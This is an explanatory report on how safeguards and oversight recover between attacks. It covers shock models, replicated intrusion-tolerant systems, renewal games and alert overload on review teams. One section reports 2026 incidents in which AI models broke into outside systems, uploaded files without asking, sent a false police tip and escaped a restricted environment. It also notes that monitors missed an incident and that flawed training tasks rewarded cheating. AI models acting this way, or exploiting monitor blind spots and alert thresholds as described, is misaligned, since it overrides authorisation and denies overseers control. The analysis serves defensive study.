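If a safeguard fails only at the *k*-th shock that comes too soon, as in Arunachalam's generalised model, its mean lifetime is *k* times as long. With *k* = 2, the safeguard in the first row of the table lasts 630 days on average, slightly longer than if it failed at the first such shock but recovered in half the time.

This assumes that the damage from a near miss never heals. Suppose instead that one sufficiently long gap between attacks restores the safeguard completely, so that it fails only after two short gaps in a row. The mean lifetime then rises to about 3,600 days, or ten years. In this example, recovering fully from a near miss extends the safeguard's lifetime far more than just surviving one does.

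Finkelstein and colleagues combine both possibilities. Their system fails after one very short gap, or after *k* fairly short gaps in a row. They illustrate this with a transistor that normally runs at 40°C and burns out above 75°C. Each electrical shock heats it by 20°C, and it needs 3 minutes to cool down. If it cools steadily, a second shock within 45 seconds burns it out. Shocks 2 minutes apart leave it a little warmer each time, and the fourth burns it out.

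Even rare, very short gaps between attacks can remove most of the benefit of surviving near misses. Suppose the safeguard that fails after two gaps in a row of less than 3 days also fails after a single gap of less than 1 day. Only 3.3% of gaps are that short, but they reduce its mean lifetime from ten years to about 820 days.

Recovery time can also change as a system ages. Goyal, Hazra and Finkelstein (2022), in *On the general δ-shock model*, criticise earlier work for treating it as fixed. An old bridge takes longer to repair after an earthquake than a new one, and a strong earthquake does more damage than a weak one. They therefore let recovery time grow with both:

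δ = δ₀ + σ₁·*t* + σ₂·*y*

*t* is the system's age when the shock arrives, *y* is the size of the shock, and σ₁ and σ₂ set how much age and size matter. A single shock above a certain size also destroys the system. The mean lifetime falls as either σ₁ or σ₂ rises.

Even slow ageing can shorten a defence's lifetime. Suppose recovery takes 3 days at first and one day longer for every 100 days of age, while shock size has no effect. With shocks every 30 days on average, the mean lifetime is 213 days, instead of 315 without ageing.

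Their model also allows shocks to cluster. Each system has its own attack rate, which the defender doesn't know in advance, so a system that has had many shocks so far can expect many more. Suppose that half of all safeguards face an attack every 20 days on average and the other half one every 60 days. The average attack rate is still one per 30 days, and recovery again takes 3 days. The first group lasts 144 days on average and the second 1,230, so the overall mean is 687 days. That is more than double the 315 days for a single common rate, but half of the defenders would do much worse than 315 days. For any one defender, the number of attacks so far is a better guide than the average across all defenders.

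Attacks that cluster in time shorten a defence's mean lifetime. If one attack makes another more likely over the next few days, for example because the method has become public, a larger share of the gaps between attacks is short. The Poisson formula then overestimates the mean lifetime, even if the average rate is correct.

Goyal and colleagues also ask when to replace a system that keeps failing. In their example, recovery time grows by 6% after every repair, and each repair takes 25% longer than the last. The average cost is lowest if the owner replaces the system after its sixth failure, because replacing it sooner would discard a system that still works reasonably well and waiting would mean ever longer repairs.

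A deliberate attacker doesn't fit any of these models, because the best moment for a second attack is just after the first. The safeguard that lasts 315 days against random attacks would last less than 3 days against someone who had two attacks ready and knew its recovery time. A model of random attacks still suits accidents, and perhaps attacks by many people who act separately and don't watch one another.

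### Guarantees against a deliberate attacker

Some computer systems have to keep working after an attacker has broken into part of them. They usually run the same service on several machines, called *replicas*, and act only on answers that enough replicas agree on. Such a system can tolerate a certain number *f* of failed replicas, including ones an attacker controls and uses to send false answers. It loses its protection when *f* + 1 replicas have failed at the same time.

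Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006), in *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, call a system *exhaustion-safe* if no possible run ever has more than *f* failed replicas at once. If failed replicas stay failed, the system must always finish its work before *f* + 1 of them can fail. A calculation that takes at most 5 days is safe if no attacker can break into *f* + 1 replicas in less than a week. A service meant to run for years is safe only if something restores the replicas along the way.

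The guarantee depends on knowing how long the system can run. Many distributed systems are *asynchronous*, meaning their designers set no upper limit on how long a computation or a message may take. Such a system may finish in an hour, but nobody can rule out a run that lasts a month, which is long enough for an attacker who needs at most two weeks to break into enough replicas. Sousa and colleagues prove that no asynchronous system can be exhaustion-safe under these conditions. The same is true of a system that has strict time limits on every step but runs indefinitely.

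This result is less alarming for accidents than for attacks. A system without the guarantee may run correctly for its whole life, and many have. If faults are random, engineers can estimate how often they occur and add enough replicas to make a fatal combination very unlikely. An attacker can aim for that combination and can slow the system down so that it runs for longer than planned.

### Recovery on a schedule

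*Proactive recovery* restores each replica to a clean state at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. The system may reload the replica's software from a protected copy, change its cryptographic keys or rearrange the contents of its memory. An attacker then has to break into *f* + 1 replicas within one recovery cycle, instead of spreading the break-ins over months.

Sousa and colleagues give a condition for this to work:

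*T*_P + *T*_D + *T*_π < *T*_min

*T*_P is the longest time between the starts of consecutive recovery rounds. *T*_π is the longest delay between the first and last replicas joining a round, and *T*_D is the longest time a round takes once all have joined. *T*_min is the shortest time in which an attacker could cause *f* + 1 failures.

Suppose recovery rounds start at most 20 minutes apart, all replicas join within a minute, and recovery then takes at most 5 minutes. An attacker who breaks into a replica just after its recovery loses it within 26 minutes. If breaking into *f* + 1 replicas takes at least 30 minutes, the attacker never holds that many at once, no matter how many break-ins occur over the system's lifetime.

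Recovery has to happen on time, but an attacker who controls a replica may prevent this, for instance by slowing the replica's clock. Sousa and colleagues therefore put the recovery mechanism in a separate, protected part of each machine, with strict limits on how long every step can take. The rest of the system can still be slow and unpredictable.

The weakest part of the condition is *T*_min, because defenders have to guess what the attacker can do. An attacker who knows of an undisclosed flaw that all the replicas share may take over all of them within seconds, faster than any practical recovery schedule. Recovery removes the intruder but not necessarily the flaw. If each replica restarts with the same software, the attacker can use the same method again, probably faster than the first time.

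For the same reason, proactive recovery would do little for a filter that lets a new jailbreak through. The jailbreak leaves the filter unchanged, so a clean copy would have the same gap. The method is useful when an attack changes the safeguard, such as when an intruder takes over the machine that runs the filter.

### Adding recovery on suspicion

If replicas recover only on a fixed schedule, an attacker who controls one can do harm until its turn to recover, even if the other replicas detect the attack. In *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues let replicas report one another. A replica has to recover early if *f* + 1 others report it. Since the attacker controls at most *f* replicas, at least one of the reports must come from a healthy one.

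If *f* + 1 replicas have definite proof that another replica is faulty, such as a forbidden message, its recovery starts immediately. If some of them only suspect a fault, recovery waits for a reserved slot in the schedule, because the replica may just be slow and taking it offline at the wrong moment could leave too few others running.

Replicas that are recovering can't do work, so the system needs extra ones. If up to *f* replicas may be hostile and up to *k* may be recovering at once, a typical asynchronous system needs at least 3*f* + 2*k* + 1 replicas in total, or six when *f* = *k* = 1.

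The system needs six replicas because it can't wait for all of them to answer. One may be recovering and a hostile one may not respond, so the system has to act once four agree. Any two groups of four out of six share at least two replicas, and at most one of these is hostile. The other is honest and won't approve contradictory decisions, so the system can't approve them either. With five replicas, the system would have to act once three agreed. Two groups of three might share only the hostile replica, which could send each group a different answer.

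Sousa and colleagues tested the method on a firewall for power grids and similar infrastructure. The firewall needs only 2*f* + *k* + 1 replicas, or four when *f* = *k* = 1, because it approves each message by a simple vote and a protected component signs the result. In 300 trial recoveries, a replica took at most 146 seconds to recover, and most of that time went to copying a clean disk image and restarting. The design allows 150 seconds per recovery and schedules each replica to recover every 20 minutes, so an attacker has at most 22.5 minutes to take over two replicas.

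In one test, a hostile replica began flooding the network after 50 seconds. With scheduled recovery alone, legitimate traffic fell to about half its normal level, and the attack continued until the replica's scheduled recovery at 300 seconds. When the system could also recover replicas on suspicion, the other replicas detected the attack at once, and traffic dipped for only a second.

The reserved slots that make this speed possible also double the length of the schedule, from 10 minutes to 20. A noisy attacker loses the replica much sooner, but a quiet one has 22.5 minutes instead of 12.5. Sousa and colleagues expect replicas to notice mainly automated attacks by viruses and worms, which make little effort to hide. A skilled intruder who behaves normally until they have compromised the second replica would benefit from the reserved slots.

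### Replicas that fail together

The firewall's designers assume that a break-in at one replica does not make a break-in at another more likely. To make this plausible, they give the replicas different operating systems and passwords, and can switch a replica to a different disk image when it recovers. Hammar and Li (2026) drop this assumption in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, because replicas may share an operating system or be in the same region when it loses power.

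In their model, a healthy replica fails in each time step with probability

*p*·(1 + number of failed replicas it depends on),

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that six replicas all depend on one another and that *p* is 1% an hour. After the first failure, the risk for each of the other five doubles to 2%. The average wait for a second failure is about 10 hours, compared with 20 if they were independent. A recovery time of 12 hours might look safe in tests of single replicas and still be too slow.

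Hammar and Li also criticise fixed schedules, which restart healthy replicas and may be slow to reach failed ones. They instead use alerts to estimate how likely each replica is to have failed, and simulate the effects of recovering it now or later. The calculation accounts for the risk that too many recoveries at once can interrupt the service, as an attack can. The method worked with up to 70 replicas and performed better than the policies in current use. TOLERANCE, a system described in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), also uses feedback to time recoveries, and adjusts how many replicas it runs.

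Both approaches depend on alerts that help indicate whether an attack has succeeded. An attacker who learns what triggers the alerts can stay below the threshold, or set off false alarms to make the defender restart healthy machines. A schedule that ignores alerts is less efficient, but an attacker can't influence it in this way.

### Should defenders renew at fixed or random times?

An attacker can learn a defender's schedule if it never changes. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a single resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost. The attacker moves by breaking in, and the defender moves by changing the password or doing a clean reinstallation. Neither can see the other's moves, and a player finds out who was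 in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

If the attacker learns nothing during the game, the defender does best to renew at fixed intervals, with a random starting point. This beats any random spacing with the same average gap. If the defender renews every 10 days and an attacker breaks in at a random moment, the attacker keeps control for 5 days on average. If the renewals instead follow a Poisson process with the same average gap, the attacker keeps control for 10 days on average, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

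The result changes if the attacker learns, on each move, when the defender last renewed. If the defender renews on a fixed schedule, the attacker can soon predict every renewal and break in again just after each one. The information is useless if renewals follow a Poisson process, because the time since the last renewal doesn't help predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best strategy is then to attack at regular intervals, or not at all if attacks cost too much.

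| Attacker | Share of time in control if renewals come exactly every 10 days | Share if renewals are random, every 10 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks every 30 days, without knowing when renewals happen | 17% | 32% |
| Attacks every 10 days, without knowing when renewals happen | 50% | 63% |
| Attacks every 10 days, learning the last renewal time on each move | almost 100% | 63% |

A defender who renews at random gives up some control against an uninformed attacker but prevents an informed one from taking nearly all of it. Random renewal is still a poor defence if the attacker can strike as often as the defender renews, because the defender then lacks control 63% of the time.

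A defender whose moves cost little enough can do better by making attacks unprofitable. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as 10 days of control are worth. If the defender renews slightly more often than every 10 days, even a perfectly timed attack costs more than it brings in, so a rational attacker stops. If the attacker doesn't know the schedule, renewing slightly more often than every 20 days is enough, because the attacker then keeps control for only half of each interval on average. Deterring an informed attacker is worthwhile only if a renewal costs the defender less than a break-in costs the attacker, but if the attacker doesn't know the schedule, a renewal can cost up to twice as much as a break-in. Because low-cost renewals matter so much, van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines, simulated computers that their owner can replace with a clean copy at little cost.

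Purely random timing also wastes some renewals, since two can fall very close together. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues had the defender wait for a fixed time after each renewal and then add a random delay. This raised the defender's score by 15% to 140%, depending on the costs. When a break-in cost twice as much as a renewal, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.72. The attacker gave up under both schedules, but with the fixed wait the defender needed only about half as many renewals.

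The case for random timing depends on the rules of the game. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) considers a game with several machines, limited budgets on both sides, and an attacker who can fully observe the defender. There, defending at regular intervals and attacking at random times are best responses to each other. A defender with many machines therefore can't simply apply advice meant for a single machine.

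Attackers may also be able to check whether they still have control without launching a new attack. Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of a password thief, who can detect a reset by trying to log in. If such checks take no effort, resetting passwords at random times offers much less protection, because the thief can begin the next attack as soon as the old password stops working. The defender must then rely on making new break-ins slow or expensive.

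In the basic game, every move also succeeds at once and always takes the same effort. In practice, a reinstallation may leave the original security hole open, which makes the second break-in easier than the first. Later versions relax some of the game's other limits. *QFlip* (2019) lets a player learn by trial and error when to move, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the contest between attacker and defender.

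A more serious limit is that the score measures time in control. That suits an intruder who wants to stay, such as a spy reading a company's email, but not one who wants to copy a single file. Copying the file takes minutes, and retaking the machine a day later doesn't undo the damage, so renewal helps only if it comes before the theft.

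## Why can many small incidents overwhelm an oversight team that could handle each one?

When an oversight team deals with incidents one at a time, they form a queue, and delays rise steeply as the team nears its capacity. Suppose each incident takes about half a day's work, so the team can close 10 a week. If 8 arrive each week, an incident takes half a week on average from arrival to closure. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two weeks. If 11 arrive, the *backlog* of unclosed incidents grows without limit.

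These figures come from a standard formula. Let λ be the number of incidents that arrive each week, μ the number the team can close, *L* the average backlog and *W* the average time from arrival to closure. A new incident waits for the *L* incidents ahead of it and then takes its own turn, so *W* = (*L* + 1)/μ. The average backlog is the number of arrivals a week times the number of weeks each one stays, so *L* = λ*W*. Putting the two together gives

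*W* = 1 / (μ − λ).

The average backlog is 4 incidents when 8 arrive a week and 19 when 9.5 arrive.

The formula assumes that incidents arrive independently at a constant average rate, as in the Poisson process of the previous section, and that the team handles them one at a time. It also assumes that most incidents take little work but a few take a lot (an exponential distribution). If every incident took exactly half a day, the average time at 9.5 incidents a week would fall from 2 weeks to about 1.05. If incidents also came at regular intervals, none would have to wait. The delays come from irregularity, because a team can't save its idle hours for busy days. Incidents that arrive in clusters cause longer delays than the formula gives.

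A burst of *n* extra incidents takes *n*/(μ − λ) weeks to clear on average. After a burst of 20, the team that normally gets 8 incidents a week needs 10 weeks to recover, and the team that gets 9.5 needs 40. If such a burst comes every six months, the first team usually clears it before the next one, but the second never catches up.

This simple queue has no tipping point, because the team closes 10 incidents a week no matter how many are waiting. If arrivals fall below 10 a week, the team eventually clears the backlog.

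### When the backlog slows the team down

Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, drop the assumption of a constant pace. They model a crew or organisation facing a stream of *interruptions*, unexpected events that stop people from finishing what they are doing. The interruptions are all routine, meaning people already know the right response, but people can't safely ignore any of them. Some need more mental steps than others, so the model counts steps instead of events.

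Interruptions pile up until someone resolves them. In the model, people want to clear all pending interruptions within one minute. Stress is the pace they would need to do this divided by their normal pace of 10 a minute, so 20 pending interruptions produce a stress level of 2.

Rising stress makes people work faster at first. Beyond a certain level it slows them down, because they lose track of what is pending, concentrate on the wrong problem and make mistakes. Any interruption they handle wrongly stays in the backlog.

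As a backlog of interruptions grows, people at first clear interruptions faster. Once they pass their peak pace, a larger backlog slows them down. The tipping point comes some way after the peak, when their pace has fallen to the rate at which interruptions arrive. Beyond that point, they clear interruptions more slowly than new ones arrive, so the backlog grows and slows them further.

The same thing can happen to the team with 10 incidents a week. Suppose it closes as many incidents a week as it has pending, up to 10, and each pending incident beyond 10 lowers its pace by a quarter of an incident a week. If 8 arrive each week, the backlog settles at 8 as long as it stays below a tipping point of 18. With 17 pending, the team closes 8.25 a week and slowly catches up. With 19 pending, it closes 7.75 a week, falls further behind, and stops closing incidents after about 14 weeks.

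| Arrivals a week | Usual backlog | Tipping point | Burst that reaches the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| 9.5 | 9.5 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The spacing of bursts matters as well as their size. A burst of 6 incidents does no lasting harm to the team that normally gets 8 a week, because it raises the backlog only to 14. A second burst of 6 pushes the team past its tipping point if it comes within about 1.6 weeks of the first. If it comes after 2 weeks, the team can still recover, but the backlog reaches 17.4 and then falls so slowly that the team needs more than 9 weeks before it can handle a third burst.

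Once the team is past its tipping point, returning to a normal workload isn't enough for it to recover. With 30 incidents pending, it closes only 5 a week, so the backlog shrinks only if fewer than 5 arrive each week. Extra staff or better methods of sorting incidents would raise the tipping point, but Rudolph and Repenning argue that such measures can't remove it as long as a large enough backlog slows people down.

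### Brief surges and bad luck

In one of their simulations, interruptions arrive at double the usual rate for a single minute. The backlog grows, people speed up, and everything returns to normal. When the surge is a fifth larger, people speed up at first, but by about the seventh minute they are resolving fewer interruptions than arrive. The system then collapses, even though the arrival rate had returned to normal minutes earlier.

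Ordinary variation in the rate of interruptions can have the same effect. Rudolph and Repenning compared two runs with the same average rate, one with twice as much variation. The system kept up throughout the steadier run. In the other, it kept up for almost an hour until a cluster of interruptions pushed it past the tipping point, and it collapsed within a few minutes.

They then ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation. The average time to collapse fell steeply as variation increased. Even at the lowest level, individual runs lasted from 78 to 15,000 minutes, so a long record of coping is weak evidence that a team will cope for the next hour.

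People can also become falsely confident, because working a little harder always succeeds until the tipping point, and they learn to respond to every surge that way. Rudolph and Repenning suggest watching for a backlog that keeps rising while the team's pace first improves and then falls, though they note that this pattern still needs testing. In the weekly example, the pace starts to fall once more than 10 incidents are pending. The warning is least useful to the busiest teams, because a team that gets 8 incidents a week can then take on 8 more before it tips, while a team that gets 9.5 can take only 2 more.

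### Two disasters and a lost aircraft

Rudolph and Repenning illustrate the model with two disasters. In March 1977, a bomb attack closed the airport at Las Palmas, and two Boeing 747s had to land at Tenerife. The KLM crew wanted to leave before they exceeded their permitted working hours. They faced narrow runways, drifting cloud and garbled messages from the control tower. The captain took off without clearance and hit the Pan Am plane, which was hidden by cloud. The crash killed 583 people. In July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew was fighting gunboats while its own gun was jammed, sometimes heard different messages in each ear, and had seven minutes to decide what the approaching plane was.

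These cases fit the model but hardly test it. Rudolph and Repenning built the model starting from the organisation theorist Karl Weick's account of Tenerife, so it was bound to match that accident. For the *Vincennes*, they infer that the crew was probably close to its tipping point. Nobody has measurements of the backlog in either case, or of how fast the crew was clearing it.

A third case concerns what a team can do when it is already overloaded. One night, five planes were waiting to land on an aircraft carrier, and three of them had mechanical trouble. The team eventually sent the worst affected plane to an airfield on land, but it ran out of fuel on the way. Its crew ejected safely, and the other four planes landed without incident. Earlier researchers treated the loss of the plane as a failure of teamwork. Rudolph and Repenning think that sending it away may have prevented something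 worse by reducing the number of problems on deck.

They also recommend fixed rules for overloads, because rethinking a problem takes time and unhandled incidents accumulate meanwhile. Climbers on Everest often agree beforehand to turn back at a set hour because they expect to judge poorly near the summit.

The most disputed part of the model is the claim that stress first helps and then harms performance. This claim, known as the Yerkes–Dodson law, goes back to 1908 experiments with mice and electric shocks, and critics doubt that it holds in other settings. Rudolph and Repenning answer that the studies that fail to confirm it mostly look at pressure lasting weeks or months, while people in their model have minutes or hours. That defence is reasonable for cockpits, but it leaves the model less well supported for an oversight team that investigates incidents over several weeks.

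### Firefighting

Over longer periods, a backlog can create more backlog even without any effect of stress. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) draws on more than five years of research on product development at US manufacturers. The companies studied often relied on *firefighting*, moving people at short notice to fix problems that appeared late in a project. Managers could be proud of this ability, and one said, "We are a good fourth-quarter team."

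In one model, a company launches one product a year while doing the early work on the next, such as finding out what customers need. When this year's product runs into trouble, managers take people off the early work to rescue it. Next year's product then has more faults, and rescuing it takes even more people away from the product after that.

This gives the company a tipping point. If it completes 60% of the planned early work in one year, it completes about 75% the next year and nearly 100% the year after. If it completes only 40%, it completes about 25% the next year and eventually none. The company recovers from a 20% increase in a single year's workload, but not from a 25% increase.

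An oversight team could fall into the same trap if it investigated incidents but neglected the checks that prevent them. This seems more likely to happen to such teams than panic, because it develops over months and requires only a shortage of staff. The evidence for the tipping point is again a simulation, but Repenning and colleagues based the simulation's feedback loop on what they had seen managers do.

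### Too many alerts

Security teams and AI oversight teams usually learn of incidents through automatic alerts. Many of these are false alarms, which take up places in the queue just as real incidents do. Suppose 9.5 alerts arrive each week, one of them is real, and the team can check 10. By the formula above, the real one takes two weeks on average to resolve. If a better detector halves the number of false alarms, 5.25 alerts arrive each week and the average falls to about one working day.

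Developers can also make alerts rarer by raising the threshold for sending one, but they then miss more real incidents. Reviewers may in effect raise the threshold themselves if they get used to dismissing alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed *training environments*, the tasks on which a model practises by trial and error, so the flawed tasks stayed in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

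Automation can handle far more alerts than people can. When Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, a first scan flagged 9.2 million. One person spending a minute on each would need more than 75 years of full-time work to check them, so Anthropic had Claude review them.

Automated reviewers also have weaknesses. Anthropic found that one set of monitors would have missed its most worrying incident. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to classify the incident as posing no real risk. Hiring more people to review alerts would not have helped, because the monitors would not have raised one.

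### AI developers' incidents in 2026

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which their models did things that nobody had authorised. The incidents themselves were spread over almost a year, and most happened during testing or training.

| Incident | Occurred | Noticed | Disclosed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models put files on public websites without asking | October 2025 and January 2026 | Not given | 16 September | New rules for reporting incidents |
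| Claude broke into outside systems during a test | January 2026 | August | 9 September | Search of 481 million records |
| Claude broke into three organisations' systems during tests | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 30 July | Hacking tests stopped on 23 July |
| An OpenAI model for long tasks misbehaved in internal use | Before 20 July | Before 20 July | 20 July | Access to the model paused |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | Before 21 July | Before 21 July | 21 July | Some research work stopped at once, then a two-week pause in some training |
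| Claude sent a false tip to a police website | 18 July | More than two months later | Police told on 7 October, public on 9 October | Changes to training |
| An OpenAI research model got out of a restricted environment | 20 September | 20 September | By 28 September | Training paused until 1 October |

Detecting Anthropic's break-ins took much longer than everything that followed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the same day and had identified all three break-ins by the next. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The earliest break-in had happened in April, so detection took 12 to 16 weeks, and the remaining steps took a week. The two organisations that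 Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

According to Anthropic, neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew that the test machines could reach the internet, and neither had reviewed the records thoroughly enough to find out. This problem differs from overload, in which alerts about the break-ins would have been waiting in the team's queue. Even a team with plenty of spare time would have missed these break-ins unless someone had decided to check the records.

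Hurry does explain part of the delay in finding the January break-in. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent to search its records in July because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed some relevant records, including those of this break-in, which the company found only in August. Anthropic also said in its July report that its models believed they were in a simulation, a claim it later decided was too strong. Both mistakes created more work, as errors do in Rudolph and Repenning's model, but the company corrected them within weeks and its investigation did not collapse.

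The false tip also took a long time to come to light. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude filled in a form about an unsolved murder while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police 81 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on to the police, so it probably did little harm, but for the same reason nobody outside the company raised the alarm. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to notice the tip. Its staff were investigating the break-ins for much of that time, so overload could have contributed to the delay, but the overlap in dates doesn't show that it did.

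### Overload before the incidents

The clearest case of overload came earlier, in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each one, and flaws began to appear faster than staff could remove or fix them. Some of the flawed tasks rewarded models for cheating.

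In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after someone had fixed them. This sharply reduced the new work reaching the oversight team.

This overload may have helped cause the later incidents. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems more than Anthropic's released models did. The experiment shows that enough flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that the smaller number of flaws in ordinary training caused the real break-ins. Anthropic later investigated its most worrying model's faulty reasoning and found no single cause.

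If the flaws did contribute, the sequence resembles firefighting, in which neglected checks lead to incidents that take up staff time. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring and paused most new product features. Repenning and colleagues would probably worry less about this reassignment than about taking people off prevention, since the pause also slowed the arrival of new things to check.

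### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's record is less informative about detection, because the company has given few dates for when it noticed its incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, quote Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, who blamed a lack of controls to catch such behaviour, combined with models that had improved faster than OpenAI expected. Under its new rules, the company aims to disclose simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, though complex cases can take longer. These targets should shorten the delay before the public hears of an incident, but they don't affect how long OpenAI takes to notice one.

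OpenAI's pauses gave it time to strengthen its safeguards. By July, it had already cut off access to one model after failures that earlier tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. At that point, the largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

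On 20 September, less than two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, a research model escaped a restricted environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the mechanism for stopping the model failed. OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." The company also held back a model that had become more persistent at its tasks.

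The September incident looks more like a second shock during recovery than a case of an overloaded team. The repairs OpenAI described in August were still incomplete a month before the incident. It is uncertain whether the unfinished part would have stopped the model, and the incident may have exposed a separate weakness.

OpenAI has since tried to keep a queue of alerts from becoming dangerous. Under the rules it published in August, its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An overloaded team would then halt the models instead of letting them run while alerts piled up, and staff wouldn't have to judge under pressure how much risk to accept. The rule works only if false alarms are rare enough that staff don't start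 dismissing alerts without checking them properly. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The company has made stopping faster too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a central system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also called for structured safety documentation before any such training continues. (A later section compares pausing with a defender's other options.)

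Slow detection explains more of the 2026 record than overload does, and detection may be getting faster. OpenAI responded to the September incident the day it happened, whereas Anthropic took months to find its earlier break-ins. However, the most recent incidents on any such list are bound to be ones that someone noticed quickly. If another September incident takes as long to discover as the January break-in did, no one will know about it until the spring of 2027.

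## Can a norm re-form between violations?

A norm recovers only when people again expect one another to follow it, unlike an oversight team, which can recover by working through its backlog. *Risk, sanctions and norm change* (Vriens, Andrighetto and Tummolini, 2024) separates this into an expectation that enough other people follow the rule and an expectation that enough of them think one should. A norm is stronger if people also expect others to object when someone breaks it.

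People who see a rule broken openly have reason to doubt that others follow it. If nobody objects, they also have reason to doubt that others care about it. Both doubts make further violations more likely.

Restoring these expectations can take much longer than damaging them. Vriens and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few violations affected people more than many acts of compliance. Suppose people expect a certain share of their colleagues to comply. If one violation lowers that share by 10 percentage points and each act of compliance they see raises it by 1 point, recovery takes ten visible acts of compliance. If the rule is to finish safety tests before a release, that takes ten months at a company with one release a month, and ten days at a company with one a day. Recovery takes even longer if compliance is hard to see. For example, few people notice when a release is held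 until the tests are finished, though a manager who skips them may attract attention.

### Disorder in the street

Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, tested whether people who see one rule broken go on to break another. In six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen, they set up a public place with or without signs of a violation and secretly watched what people did. In one, they attached a flyer to each bicycle in an alley without bins and counted how many cyclists littered. Each condition had between 44 and 77 observations.

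| Violation that people saw or heard | What they could do wrong | Did it without the violation | Did it with the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti beside a sign forbidding it | Litter | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a ban | Take a forbidden shortcut | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park | Litter | 30% | 58% |
| Illegal fireworks | Litter | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a postbox | Steal an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 27% |
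| Litter around a postbox | Steal an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 25% |

People broke a different rule from the one they saw broken, so they were not simply copying. Keizer and colleagues think that signs of disregard for one rule weaken the wish to behave properly in general, so people act more on convenience or gain. They doubt that people just thought the police were less likely to catch them. Police in Groningen generally tolerate littering but not theft, so a thief can infer little from litter about the chance of getting caught.

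The effect appeared almost immediately, since people had only just arrived. Nobody measured how long it lasted, or whether the same people behaved better once the wall was clean. Keizer and colleagues warn that after disorder has spread from one norm to others, removing the graffiti may no longer be enough, but they did not test this.

Volker (2017) repeated and extended the original research in 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods, and found a smaller effect. The broken windows theory is the stronger claim that visible disorder in a neighbourhood leads to more crime, but Northeastern University (2019) reports that its researchers found no such causal effect. These findings could both be right if people soon recover from seeing disorder.

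### Learning how common violations are

Many violations happen out of sight. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in 1968 that this protects norms, because people who knew how often others broke the rules would feel less bound by them. *Lifting the veil of ignorance* (Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, 2015) tested the idea on 466 people. Each rolled a die in private and reported the result. Nobody could check an individual roll, so participants had no reason to fear punishment. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs and a 6 paid nothing, so honest reports would average 2.5 francs.

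Some participants then saw how others had reported, either in their own group or in an earlier experiment, and everyone rolled again. *“The Preventive Effect of Ignorance” on the Compliance with Social Norms*, an earlier presentation of the experiment by Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, puts the effect of this information at about half a franc, since average claims rose by about a quarter of a franc among informed participants and fell by about as much among the rest. The norm thus weakened within one roll, and the experiment ended too soon to show whether it recovered.

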